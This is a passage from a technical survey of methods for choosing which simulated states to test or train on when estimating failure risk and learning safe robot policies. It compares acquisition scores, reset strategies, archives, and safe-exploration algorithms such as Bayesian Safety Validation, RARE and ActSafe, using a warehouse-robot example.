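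With a continuous state space, J has no convenient formula. Bect and colleagues replace it with upper bounds built from the misclassification chance, averaged over a random sample of states from the deployment distribution. For each candidate, the program tries a range of possible results (12 were enough), updates the Gaussian process for each and recomputes the average. This is slow for large samples, so they keep only the states that the surrogate is most likely to misclassify. Keeping about 200 made almost no difference to performance.

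The score is also short-sighted, since it rates each run as though it were the last. Planning the whole sequence of runs would be optimal in principle, but Bect and colleagues note that the calculation becomes intractable beyond a few steps.

Their method assumes a deterministic simulator. *Sequential design of experiments to estimate a probability of exceeding a threshold* (2017) extends the idea to simulators with random outcomes, where each state has its own probability of exceeding a limit. It chooses runs to reduce the error in that probability across the state space, so the results remain useful under many other deployment distributions, such as when the robot moves to a warehouse with a busier dock. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) applies a related correction to storm loads on structures at sea. Its score favours conditions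 that contribute most to the failure probability, and combines this with how much a run would reduce error across all the candidates, not just at the simulated point.

### The scores side by side

| Starting state | Standard deviation | Entropy | Information gain | Misclassification chance (threshold 0.2) | Standard deviation × frequency | Expected cut in variance of overall rate (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
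| Open floor | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.007 | near 0 | **0.0143** | **3.2** |
| Crossing | 0.076 | **0.69** | 0.012 | near 0 | 0.0061 | 0.87 |
| Ramp | 0.194 | 0.56 | 0.104 | **49%** | 0.0029 | 1.7 |
| Dock | **0.289** | **0.69** | **0.193** | 20% | 0.0014 | 0.69 |

Each kind of state ranks first, or ties for first, in at least one column. Statistical refinement can't settle which column is right, because the columns serve different needs, so the score has to be chosen to suit the aim. Someone drawing a risk map should use the standard deviation or the information gain and start at the dock. An engineer setting up a filter with a threshold of 0.2 should start on the ramp. An inspector who wants a single failure rate should start on the open floor, and would waste runs by using the risk map's score.

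The warehouse's owner wants a better policy, but none of these columns measures how much the policy could improve. Scores based on regret and learnability, which are used to choose training scenarios, address that.

Suppose the owner wants to know which speed limits keep the chance of a collision below 1%, averaged over the unpredictable behaviour of people nearby. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) studies problems of this form and shows that the tester needs to locate only part of the boundary between failing and safe combinations of speed and behaviour, the part that could move a speed limit across the 1% line. A plain boundary score would also use runs on the rest of the boundary.

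### Bayesian Safety Validation

A tester may have several aims at once. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, handles this by simulating three states per round, using a different score to choose each one.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts a failure probability f̂(x) with standard deviation σ̂(x). Since the simulator returns only pass or fail, the method converts each result into log-odds, fits the Gaussian process to the log-odds, and converts the predictions back into probabilities. The tester supplies p(x), a model of how likely each state is in operation. Round t then goes as follows.

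1. *Exploration.* The first run goes to the state with the largest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant that sets how fast the influence of p fades.
2. *Boundary refinement.* The second goes to the state with the largest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the predicted failure probability is 0.5.
3. *Failure sampling.* The third is a random draw from the states that the surrogate classes as failures, in proportion to p(x). A state counts as a failure here if f̂ + 0.1 σ̂ is at least 0.5, so borderline cases are included.
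4. The tester simulates all three states and refits the surrogate.

After the last round, the method estimates the overall failure probability from the surrogate. For a deterministic system with two inputs, it classifies every point on a 500-by-500 grid and adds up the operational likelihood of the predicted failures. For a system with random outcomes, it uses the actual results with importance weights.

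The exponent 1/αt makes the frequency weighting fade over successive rounds. With α = 1, a state a thousand times rarer than another has a thousandth of its weight in round 1, half its weight in round 10 and 93% of it in round 100. The exploration score therefore starts as the standard deviation times frequency and approaches the standard deviation alone. In the warehouse, with the uncertainties held fixed, the score would be highest for the open floor in round 1, the ramp in round 2 and the dock from round 3 onwards. The weighting fades so quickly here that the common states get very little priority. Someone with 100 runs who cares strongly about the overall rate would want a smaller α.

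Boundary refinement should be trusted less when outcomes are random. The product f̂(1 − f̂) is the variance of the next pass-or-fail result, and this variance draws a learner to the crossing. Without the frequency weight, the boundary score computed from the warehouse's posteriors is 0.279 for the dock and 0.258 for the crossing, so only the small extra term in σ̂ separates them. Moss and colleagues recognise that random outcomes blur the boundary and suggest drawing states in proportion to the score instead of always choosing the highest-scoring state. That spreads the runs out, but the crossing would still receive a large share.

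### How well the three scores work

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three invented problems with two inputs and a known answer. One had a single region of failures modelled on a real runway detector, one had two separate squares, and one had three smooth regions. They also fitted the same Gaussian process to states chosen in other ways, so that any difference came from the choice of states. After 999 runs, the errors in the estimated failure probability were:

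| Problem | Three scores | Uniform random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.67% | 26% |
| Two squares | 0.73% | 17% |
| Three smooth regions | 0.12% | 4.9% |

A Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the inputs without using any results, did about as well on the third problem, though its estimate was less stable. Plain random sampling from the operational model produced no estimate on the first problem, even with a budget of 252,500 runs.

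To find out what each score contributed, they ran the two-squares problem with every combination of scores, using 90 runs and five repetitions for each.

| Scores in use | Runs that failed | Error in failure probability | Relative likelihood of the likeliest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% | 0.0003 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% | 0.0003 |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% | 0.0019 |
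| Exploration and boundary | 19% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 44% | 25% | 0.0020 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% | 0.0017 |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% | 0.0024 |

Boundary refinement alone found plenty of failures, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94% because it kept refining one region, the same weakness that Yeh measured. Exploration alone came within a percentage point of the full method's error, a gap too small to draw conclusions from with five repetitions. Adding just one of the other two scores to exploration made the estimate worse. Exploration alone did not find as realistic an example of failure, since the most likely one it found was about eight times less likely to occur in operation than the full method's. That difference may matter more than the small gap in error to an engineer who has to fix the system.

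Another test used a simulated agent that must estimate its position from noisy readings, so runs from the same starting state can end differently. In a version where failures were rare, about 9% of the method's runs failed, compared with 0.041% of runs drawn from the operational model, and the method gave a steadier estimate from fewer runs. In a version where about 15% of ordinary runs failed, the method found more failures but its estimate was no better. Targeting does little to improve an overall estimate when random sampling already finds many failures.

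The real case was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The simulated approaches varied in glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and a run counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability in operation was 0.0058, or about one approach image in 170, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Random sampling from the operational model would have produced about six failures in 999 runs.

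Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so this case shows how many failures the method finds, but not how accurate its estimate is. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which Moss and colleagues recommend learning from flight records. This case has only two inputs, so a few hundred runs can cover the whole space. A warehouse scene with several people and vehicles has dozens of inputs, too many to cover with a grid.

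### Learning which states are safe

Some methods learn a *safe set*, the states from which the robot can avoid failure, instead of a failure probability. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method of this kind for robots that learn on real hardware, where each fall takes time and may break a leg. It measures the safety of a state by how many of the available actions leave the robot able to avoid failure indefinitely. The measure is zero if the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing, as when a loaded robot is already sliding too fast down a ramp.

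A Gaussian process predicts this measure for each state and action. At every step, the method considers only the actions that it predicts, with enough confidence, will keep the measure above a minimum. The acquisition score is the ordinary standard deviation of the prediction, and the method takes the action with the highest score. If no action qualifies, it takes the safest one available.

Heim and colleagues choose actions from the cautious set but compute the measure from a more optimistic one. The robot observes the measure directly only when it fails, and otherwise updates its estimate from the estimate at the next state, much as a safety critic does. If the estimate started out too pessimistic, the robot would rule out safe actions for lack of evidence.

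In simulation, the method nearly recovered the true safe set of a hovering spacecraft after 250 samples, with a failure rate of 8%. For a model of a running leg, it reached a slightly conservative approximation after 500 samples, with the same failure rate. Both systems had only one state variable and one action. The method gives no guarantee while it is learning, and old samples keep outdated estimates that can interfere with newer ones.

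*An Active Parameter Learning Approach to The Identification of Safe Regions* (Raghavan and Johansson, 2024) describes an even more cautious method. An agent, such as a drone looking for a landing place, moves between the cells of a map, and on each visit a human overseer reports whether the cell can be trusted. If p̂ is the estimated probability that the overseer will trust a cell, the agent goes to the cell where p̂(1 − p̂) is smallest. This is the reverse of uncertainty sampling, because the agent goes where it can best predict the overseer's answer. Once the estimate for a cell has settled, the agent removes that cell from its list and moves to the next.

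In an example with nine cells, the method labelled the five most trusted cells safe and the other four unsafe. The true probabilities were 0.72 to 0.9 for the safe cells and 0.54 to 0.6 for the unsafe ones. The method did not visit the unsafe cells after the first 350 steps, when their estimates were still rough. For example, one estimate was 0.475 when the true value was 0.56.

However, p̂(1 − p̂) is the same at 0.05 as at 0.95, so the agent favors a cell that is almost certainly dangerous as much as one that is almost certainly safe. The example could not show this because every cell in it had a true probability above 0.5. The labels are also relative, because the rule sets its threshold from the cells themselves and tends to mark about half of them safe.

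Caution of this kind makes sense when failures cause damage. In a simulator, a crash is no worse than any other run, and runs near the edge of the safe set help locate that edge. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) use a simulator and deliberately sample near the edge. Their *reachable set* contains every state from which a given policy gets the system to its target within a time limit without breaking a constraint. A neural network provides a first guess at this set as a function h(x), which is positive inside the set and negative outside. They aim to correct the errors in this guess with few runs, then bound the errors that remain.

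The method starts with several thousand states drawn uniformly from the state space, none of them simulated. The score of each is its closeness to the edge,

a(x) = 1 − |h(x)| / max |h|

and each round simulates the state with the highest score and refits h.

Such a score is only a guess at where h is wrong, so it cannot support a guarantee by itself. Deglurkar and colleagues correct it with *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a safety margin. They simulate a separate random set of states, compare the score at each one with the actual error (1 if h has the wrong sign, 0 if not), and add a margin to the score large enough to cover most of the gaps. The loop stops when the corrected score is below a limit for every remaining candidate.

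The guarantee rests on an argument about compression. If a few simulated states were enough to produce the final set, and none of the thousands left over would have changed it, then a new state drawn in the same way probably would not change it either. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β − δ,

P(h misclassifies a new state) ≤ ε̄ + α + ε_α

The term ε̄ grows with the number of states the loop had to simulate. α is the share of gaps that the margin may fail to cover, and is unrelated to the constant in Bayesian Safety Validation. ε_α accounts for the limited size of the calibration set. The tests used β = 0.1 and a negligible δ, which gives a confidence of about 90%.

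The test case was a simulated drone overtaking another on the way to a gate. The full state has 12 dimensions, and the tests varied two, three or four of them at a time. The bound on the misclassification rate was about 10% in two dimensions, 17% in three and 21% in four. The conformal correction accounted for 8, 15 and 20 of those percentage points. The method used fewer runs than nearly all versions of two earlier methods and balanced the two kinds of error better, though some of those versions had much tighter bounds, down to 0.3% with the most runs. The earlier methods' guarantees cover only unsafe states wrongly included in the set, while the new method's guarantee also covers safe states wrongly left out.

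The most relevant comparison for acquisition scores is between sampling near the edge and choosing states at random. Both needed about as many runs and ended with similar bounds, but sampling near the edge tended to produce a more accurate set. The bound depends on the number of runs and the calibration set, so choosing states well does little to improve it.

The number of runs depends as much on a practical workaround, shrinking the score each round, as on the learning. Some candidate always lies near the edge, so the score alone would never fall below the stopping limit of 0.3. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a further 0.95 each round, so a state on the edge takes about 24 rounds to drop below the limit. They counted any attempt that went beyond 70 rounds as a failure and left it out of the comparisons. In two dimensions, the calibration set took 112 runs and the initial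 fit another 40, so more than half of the runs in every successful attempt went to states that the score had not chosen.

The guarantee also applies to states drawn uniformly, not to states as they occur in deployment. The theorem would still hold if the 10% of states that h may misclassify included the ones the drone flies through most often.

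## Getting the simulation to the chosen state

Choosing a state to simulate helps only if a run can start in that state or reach it. Suppose the highest-scoring state in the warehouse is a loaded robot entering the dock while a forklift reverses towards it. The tester may be able to load that scene directly into the simulator. Otherwise the robot has to drive to it, and planning the route requires a model of how the robot moves. With a physical robot, failures do damage, so the route must also avoid places that might be unsafe.

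### Resetting the simulator

Resetting takes the least simulation time, because the simulator doesn't have to run through the steps leading to the chosen state. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a global simulator, which can start from any state, from a local simulator, which can return only to states that earlier runs visited. With a global simulator, the tester can set up the dock scene by hand, but might create one that could never occur, such as a robot at top speed in a gap too short to accelerate in. A local simulator avoids this problem because an earlier run reached every saved state, but it cannot start at the dock until some run has been there.

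A saved state must contain more than positions and speeds. For robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also saves the clock, the number of steps so far, the quantities from which the simulator computes observations, and the state of the random number generator. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) adds task-specific details, such as whether contact with a target surface has already happened. If the policy takes the last few camera images as input, the snapshot must include them, or the policy will start the run with images from a different moment.

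Restoring the random number generator's state with each snapshot replays the same disturbances. This does no harm in *OPTS-TTPO*, where the policy draws new actions after each reset. But if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, 20 runs from one snapshot will all end the same way, so the tester has to reseed the generator after each reset to estimate the risk.

Some simulators also contain variables that sensor readings do not reveal, such as whether the forklift driver is about to turn. To restart from recorded readings, a tester has to guess the values of these variables. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) shows that a guess can produce the right next observation and still distort later ones, because the wrong hidden state persists. A risk estimate based on such a restart can therefore be wrong.

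Changing the starting states can also mislead a learner when information is hidden. A card player's best move depends on how likely each opposing hand is, and choosing the starting states changes those odds. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) finds that this can bias the strategies players learn, and that training on several tasks at once reduces the bias.

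### Archives of visited states

A local simulator is more useful if the learner keeps a good collection of snapshots. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an archive for this purpose in games where rewards are so rare that ordinary exploration never finds them. The algorithm picks a state from the archive, returns to it without random actions, explores from there, and adds any new states it finds. A later version, *First return, then explore* (2020), groups similar states into cells so that the archive does not fill with near-duplicates. It returns to a state either by restoring the simulator or by running a policy trained to reach a given goal.

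Starting from a saved state can greatly reduce the exploration needed. An agent that acts at random and must get ten two-way choices right succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, but it succeeds half the time from a snapshot taken after nine correct choices. *Data-Augmented Game Starts* cites an earlier result that starting from states along a single demonstration reduces exploration from exponential to quadratic.

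Other researchers choose start states to suit the task. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots from a wide variety of task-relevant states, many in parallel, and the robots learn skilled manipulation without an exploration bonus. That approach suits simulators in which runs take little compute. Mehra (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, found that choosing start states by how safe they were, judged by episode length, made learning much faster on a task with rare rewards.

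### RARE: restarting where the policy could do better

Go-Explore tends to return to the states it has seen least, whether or not the agent fails there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also uses an archive of states, but chooses among them based on the agent's measured performance. Its method, RARE, alternates between learning stages, which train the policy, and evaluation stages, which measure the policy's performance from each archived state.

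In their main test, Racetrack, a car on a grid must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The car can change its speed only a little at each step, so it has to brake well before a bend. Depending on the map, a quarter or half of its attempts to accelerate or brake fail at random. The agent receives 100 points for finishing, loses 20 for crashing and otherwise gets nothing.

A learning stage repeats five steps.

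1. RARE picks a starting state from the archive or from the task's original starts.
2. It restores the simulator to that state, or runs a goal-reaching policy if the simulator cannot reset.
3. The agent drives until the episode ends.
4. RARE adds the most informative states from the episode to the archive. It looks either for states where the predicted value jumps unexpectedly from one step to the next, or for unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and the imitation is poor on inputs that the agent has rarely seen.
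5. The agent updates its policy from stored experience.

RARE runs an evaluation stage after every 10,000 episodes, out of 100,000 in total. It first cuts the archive to a fixed size (between 127 and 292 states, depending on the map), either by keeping one state from each cluster or by choosing states as far apart as possible. It then runs the current policy repeatedly from every remaining state and from the original starts, until it has estimated each success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

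RARE then estimates the regret, the gap between the best achievable result from a state and the current policy's result. Nobody knows the best achievable result, so RARE substitutes the best result it measured near that state in earlier evaluations. If it has never evaluated a nearby state, it assumes a perfect score is possible, which sends the agent there in the next learning stage.

Finally, RARE chooses each starting state with probability proportional to its priority. To calculate the priority, it adds 0.2 to the estimated regret, so that no state drops out entirely, and multiplies the sum by 1 − ψ for an original start or by ψ for an archived state. The weight ψ is the policy's average success rate from the original starts, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. While the policy rarely succeeds from those starts, ψ is 0.2, and an original start is four times as likely to be chosen as an archived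 state with the same regret. Once the policy usually succeeds, ψ rises to 0.8 and the ratio reverses. The limits keep the original starts in use so that the agent does not forget the task it was built for.

The share of runs that begin at an original start depends on how many states each group contains, as well as on the weights ψ and 1 − ψ. With two original starts and 151 archived states, all with equal regret, the original starts would get only about 5% of the runs even when ψ is 0.2. Scaling each group separately would fix this by making 1 − ψ the actual share.

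On the map that Gros and colleagues use as an illustration, the trained car reached the finish with these probabilities:

| Method | Where training runs start | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | Original starts only | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | Archived states, mostly the least visited | 0.65 |
| RARE | Original and archived states, by regret | 0.74 |

RARE also did better than the other methods on two of three other comparison maps, and about as well as they did on the easiest. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, ordinary deep Q-learning never found the goal. Go-Explore found it, and RARE did better still. These averages include only the training attempts in which the agent learned to reach the goal, so they are weak evidence of how often training fails.

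A separate test shows why Gros and colleagues use regret instead of the plain success rate. They built a map with a region from which even a perfect driver would often crash. When RARE chose states by low success alone, it kept training in that region even though the policy could hardly improve there. When it used regret, it trained there enough to learn the route and then moved on, and the final policy was better. Similarly, half the runs from the warehouse crossing fail, but extra training there is worthwhile only if some policy could do better.

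However, the regret estimate is unreliable in areas where the policy has always done badly. The best result measured nearby is also bad, so the estimate is close to zero. After the first evaluation, a hard but learnable state can look the same as a hopeless one, and only the added 0.2 keeps it in use.

A greater obstacle for slow simulators is the number of runs the evaluations require. Estimating a success rate near 0.5 to within 0.05 takes about 385 runs, so evaluating 151 states could take 58,000 runs. That is nearly six times the 10,000 training episodes between evaluations. Even if every success rate were 0.9, the total would be about 21,000. At 320 seconds per run, 58,000 runs would occupy one machine for seven months. With a simulator that slow, the tester would have to evaluate only a few states, accept much larger errors, or use a surrogate to estimate most of the values.

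### Restarting where the agent broke a rule

A method that needs less computation skips the evaluations and restarts episodes near past violations. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules such as a speed limit or a ban on collisions. When the agent breaks the rule, the method takes the state just before the violation and draws a small box around it, allowing each measurement to vary within a narrow interval. It merges nearly identical boxes so that one common accident does not dominate the set. Each new episode starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise from a state drawn uniformly from the whole state space. ε falls steadily during training, so uniform starts gradually replace starts from the boxes.

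The researchers added the method to two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, in versions that penalise the agent for exceeding a limit on violations. They trained each combination 50 times. The table gives the share of training steps at which agents violated their constraint.

| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot, speed limit | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
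| Two-legged running robot, speed limit | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid, no overloads | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Robot navigation, no collisions | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The gains were large for the two running tasks and small for navigation. Violations became more common on the power grid. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to retraining the agent while the grid is unstable, and report that the agent eventually managed the grid better than the standard versions. The method assumes that states near a violation are also dangerous. This may not hold in a power grid, where small changes can have large effects, so there they restarted from the exact recorded states instead of from boxes.

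For the navigation robot, a verification program calculated the share of each of three chosen boxes that would lead the final policy into a collision. In the versions without the penalty, ε-retrain lowered PPO's share in all three boxes, including from 0.59% to 0.22% in the worst one. TRPO's share fell slightly in two boxes but rose from 0.8% to 1% in the third.

Returning to past failures improves a policy but is a poor way to complete a risk map. All 20 failures in the warehouse so far happened in runs that started at the crossing. If the failures also occurred at the crossing, every box would be there, where the learner has already estimated the risk fairly well. The dock would get no box until a run failed there.

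### Planning a path through a learned model

If the simulator cannot reset to the chosen state, the robot has to travel there. It can plan the route using a learned model of its own motion, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and gives a standard deviation σ for each prediction. Planning with this model takes little compute, so the tester can compare thousands of routes before making one real run.

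In *ActSafe* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues choose the policy whose path should pass through the most uncertainty:

maximise over policies π and plausible models f: E[σ(s₀, a₀) + σ(s₁, a₁) + … ]

Here s and a are the states and actions that result when the robot follows policy π and moves as model f predicts. A model is plausible if it stays within the confidence limits derived from the data.

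Maximising over f as well as π is called optimism about unknown dynamics. Suppose the data leave it unclear whether a loaded robot can climb the warehouse ramp. A planner that used only the average prediction might predict that the robot would stall, and so never send it to the unexplored area at the top. An optimistic planner plans as if the robot can get there. The run then either collects data from the top or, if the robot stalls, provides data that correct the model of the ramp.

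For safety the planner does the opposite. It accepts a policy only if the expected total cost stays within the budget d under the worst plausible model:

max over plausible f of J(π, f) ≤ d

where J is the expected total cost. If the data still allow for the robot rolling back into someone at a cost above the budget, the ramp is off limits, however much the robot might learn there. As the data rule out the worst models, more policies pass the test and the robot can go further.

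The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode with high probability, and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe from the beginning. The working versions approximate the worst case by either taking the highest cost among several simulated paths or adding a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain.

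The first tests of ActSafe used Gaussian processes on two small systems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored each for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that planned with the average prediction broke them, as did OPAX, an explorer with no safety constraint, but both achieved a higher final reward than ActSafe.

On harder tasks, where a simulated robot had to navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They trained for 5 million steps and limited the total penalty for unsafe behavior to 25 per 1,000-step episode. An untrained network cannot predict what is safe, so they exempted the first 200,000 steps (4%) from the limit and used them to calibrate the model. After that, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. When they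 removed most of the reward signals that guide the robot to its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once across three tasks.

The safety constraint can speed up exploration. In a version of the cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored unsafe states, most of which didn't help with the task. But 1 million steps is 1,000 episodes, which would take nearly four days at 320 seconds each. With 100 runs left, this approach is realistic only for systems as simple as the first two.

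The quantity σ also measures uncertainty about motion rather than risk. A patch of rough floor may make the robot's path hard to predict without endangering anyone, and ActSafe would still send the robot there. At the dock, the model may predict the robot's motion accurately while the frequency of forklifts remains uncertain. To build a risk map, it is better to plan towards states where the predicted failure probability is uncertain, and to use the motion model only to find the route.

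### Safe sets and expanders

Many methods for collecting data safely maintain two sets of states. The *pessimistic safe set* contains states that are safe even if every uncertain quantity takes its worst plausible value. The larger *optimistic safe set* contains every state that could still turn out to be safe. States outside the optimistic set are almost certainly unsafe, so the learner can ignore them.

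Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use these sets in an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP. The algorithm is given the state that each action leads to, but not how safe each state is. Every state s has a safety value g(s), and the robot must stay in states where g(s) is at or above a limit h. The robot starts with a few states known to be safe and gets a noisy measurement of g at each state it visits. The algorithm also assumes that g changes by at most L per unit of distance.

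This last assumption lets a measurement in one place certify others. If l(s′) is the lower confidence limit for the safety value at a certified state s′, then a state s is also safe if

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the safety value is the robot's margin against tipping over, the limit h is 0, and the margin can change by at most 0.1 per metre. At the foot of the ramp, the robot estimates a margin between 0.3 and 0.5. Everything within 3 metres is then certainly safe, because the margin cannot fall from 0.3 to 0 over a shorter distance. Points 3 to 5 metres away might be safe, because a margin of 0.5 could last that long. This measurement gives no reason to expect points beyond 5 metres to be safe.

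A state can be certified only if it is safe and the robot can enter it from the current safe set and get back through certified states. A narrow bay that the robot could enter but not reverse out of would not be certified, even if nothing in it were dangerous.

The algorithm then looks for *expanders*, certified states from which one action would lead to an uncertified state that may be safe. On the ramp these lie near the 3-metre line. The robot goes to the expander with the widest confidence interval, staying inside the certified set and taking measurements on the way. If there are no expanders, it goes to the most uncertain certified state. Exploration ends when every interval in the certified set is narrow enough, and the robot then concentrates on earning reward. Choosing the widest interval is ordinary uncertainty sampling, but restricting the choice to expanders favours measurements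 that can enlarge the certified set.

CoLSAFE-MDP estimates the safety value at each point by averaging nearby measurements. It keeps running totals for every grid cell, so updates don't slow down as data accumulates, as they do with a Gaussian process. Murali and colleagues tested it on real terrain data from Mars, counting slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. CoLSAFE-MDP never entered an unsafe state, while the earlier method entered one once.

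They also report 1,979 certified states, against 674 for the earlier method. The larger figure cannot be a count of distinct safe cells, because the terrain was a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. The earlier method also ran with a rule that stops expanding the safe set early, which may explain some of the difference.

The saving in computing time matters for a rover with a weak processor, but much less when the simulator is slow. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. If each iteration involves a five-minute simulation, saving ten seconds of calculation doesn't make up for the extra iterations, and the Gaussian process would probably be the better choice.

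### Why a cautious learner stays uncertain about danger

Uncertainty sampling conflicts with caution. Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAMBA* that a learner which avoids unsafe states collects little data there, so its model stays most uncertain about them. If the same learner seeks out uncertainty, it will head for those unsafe states. In their maps of a simulated pendulum and a double pendulum on a cart, entropy, used as the uncertainty score, rose mostly in the unsafe regions.

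SAMBA uses a different score. It leaves out one past data point at a time and measures how much the model's prediction at a candidate state changes. The score is the average change:

ζ(x) = average over i of KL(prediction at x without point i, prediction at x with all points)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is low far from all the data, where removing one point doesn't change the prediction. It is higher near the data, in places where the prediction still depends heavily on individual points. SAMBA combines this score with a limit on the average cost of the worst runs. The limit keeps most of the data in safe regions, so the score keeps exploration close to those regions too.

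In tests on three simulated systems, SAMBA needed between 1,600 and 5,000 samples, compared with a million for model-free methods. Most of that reduction came from using a model. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also tested a learner with a similar Gaussian-process model and safety constraints but without the new score, and it needed up to 6,000 samples. SAMBA's total safety cost during training was 13% to 50% lower than that learner's, depending on the task. This gain is useful but much smaller than the difference of several orders of magnitude between SAMBA and the model-free methods.

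This score is counterproductive for learning risk in a simulator. It gives the dock a low value because no data lie nearby, but that lack of data is the reason to simulate the dock. The score makes sense on a physical robot, where the learner has to accept that some dangerous areas will stay unexplored.

### Requiring uncertainty instead of rewarding it

Methods that learn a task and explore at the same time often add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. The bonus is hard to set because the robot hardly explores if it is too small and keeps exploring places irrelevant to its task if it is too large. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bonus with a minimum on the total uncertainty along the robot's path. The robot follows the safe policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet this minimum.

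An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the warehouse robot has three safe routes:

| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Usual aisle | 10 | 1 |
| Past the ramp | 7 | 3 |
| Around the whole warehouse | 3 | 8 |

With a bonus of λ per unit of uncertainty, the robot takes the usual aisle whenever λ is below 1 and tours the warehouse whenever it is above 1. No value of λ makes it go past the ramp. If the route must instead have an uncertainty of at least 2, the robot goes past the ramp, because that is the highest-reward route that meets the minimum. If the usual aisle had an uncertainty of 2.5, the minimum would have no effect and the robot would take the aisle.

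This method tests safety more strictly than planning with an average model does. The learner samples complete models of the robot's motion, each consistent with the available information, and accepts a policy only if it stays within the safety limit, less a small margin, in every model. The proof of safety requires enough models that at least one is likely to be close to the truth. That number can be very large, so the experiments used only 30 models drawn from a Gaussian process, or five neural networks for harder problems. The neural-network version has no safety proof.

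On the pendulum and cart tasks, the method stayed within the limits throughout training in the main experiments, while planning with the average model broke them. It also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes purely on exploration. The researchers then tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle. They gave it 25,000 steps recorded from a safe but slow policy, trained it on the car for 75 episodes, and repeated the experiment three times. The car improved on the original policy and stayed within its collision budget, while a version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

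The minimum still needs tuning. Vignola and colleagues chose it by experiment because they could not easily calculate the value their theory requires. When they set it too high, no safe policy could meet it, and the method soon stopped exploring and behaved as if there were no minimum.

The method also uses that behaviour as its signal to stop. When no safe policy would pass through enough uncertainty, the learner has little left to discover from the policies it considers safe. It may still have much to learn from other policies. If every route to the dock fails the safety test, for example, exploration can end with the dock's risk as uncertain as at the start.

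## Choosing which stored experience and training scenarios to repeat

Training again on recorded steps from an old run requires computation but no new simulation, but starting a new run in a scenario the learner has already seen uses up the simulation budget like any other run. Researchers call both "replay", so readers cannot tell from a method's name whether it requires new runs.

Stored data are worth using more than once when training a neural network such as a safety critic, because each update changes the weights only slightly and a single pass leaves much of the information unused. Rereading the same 102 results would not improve a risk estimate made by counting, as in the warehouse tables. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe replay as replacing some of the experience an agent needs with computation and memory, which are often easier to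 obtain. The game-playing agent they started from kept its last million *transitions*, each recording one step (the state, action, reward and next state), and trained on each about eight times.

### Prioritised experience replay

That agent picked stored transitions uniformly at random. Schaul and colleagues showed how inefficient this can be, using a chain of n states in which any wrong action ends the episode and only the last state gives a reward. Random actions reach the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so almost every stored transition comes from a failure. When they used hindsight to pick the most useful transition at each step, the agent learned exponentially faster than with uniform replay.

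A real learner has no such hindsight, so they used the size of the prediction error instead. The error δ is the gap between the value the network predicts for a transition and the target computed from the reward and the prediction for the next state. Each transition gets a priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every transition in use, and the learner picks transition i with probability

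P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

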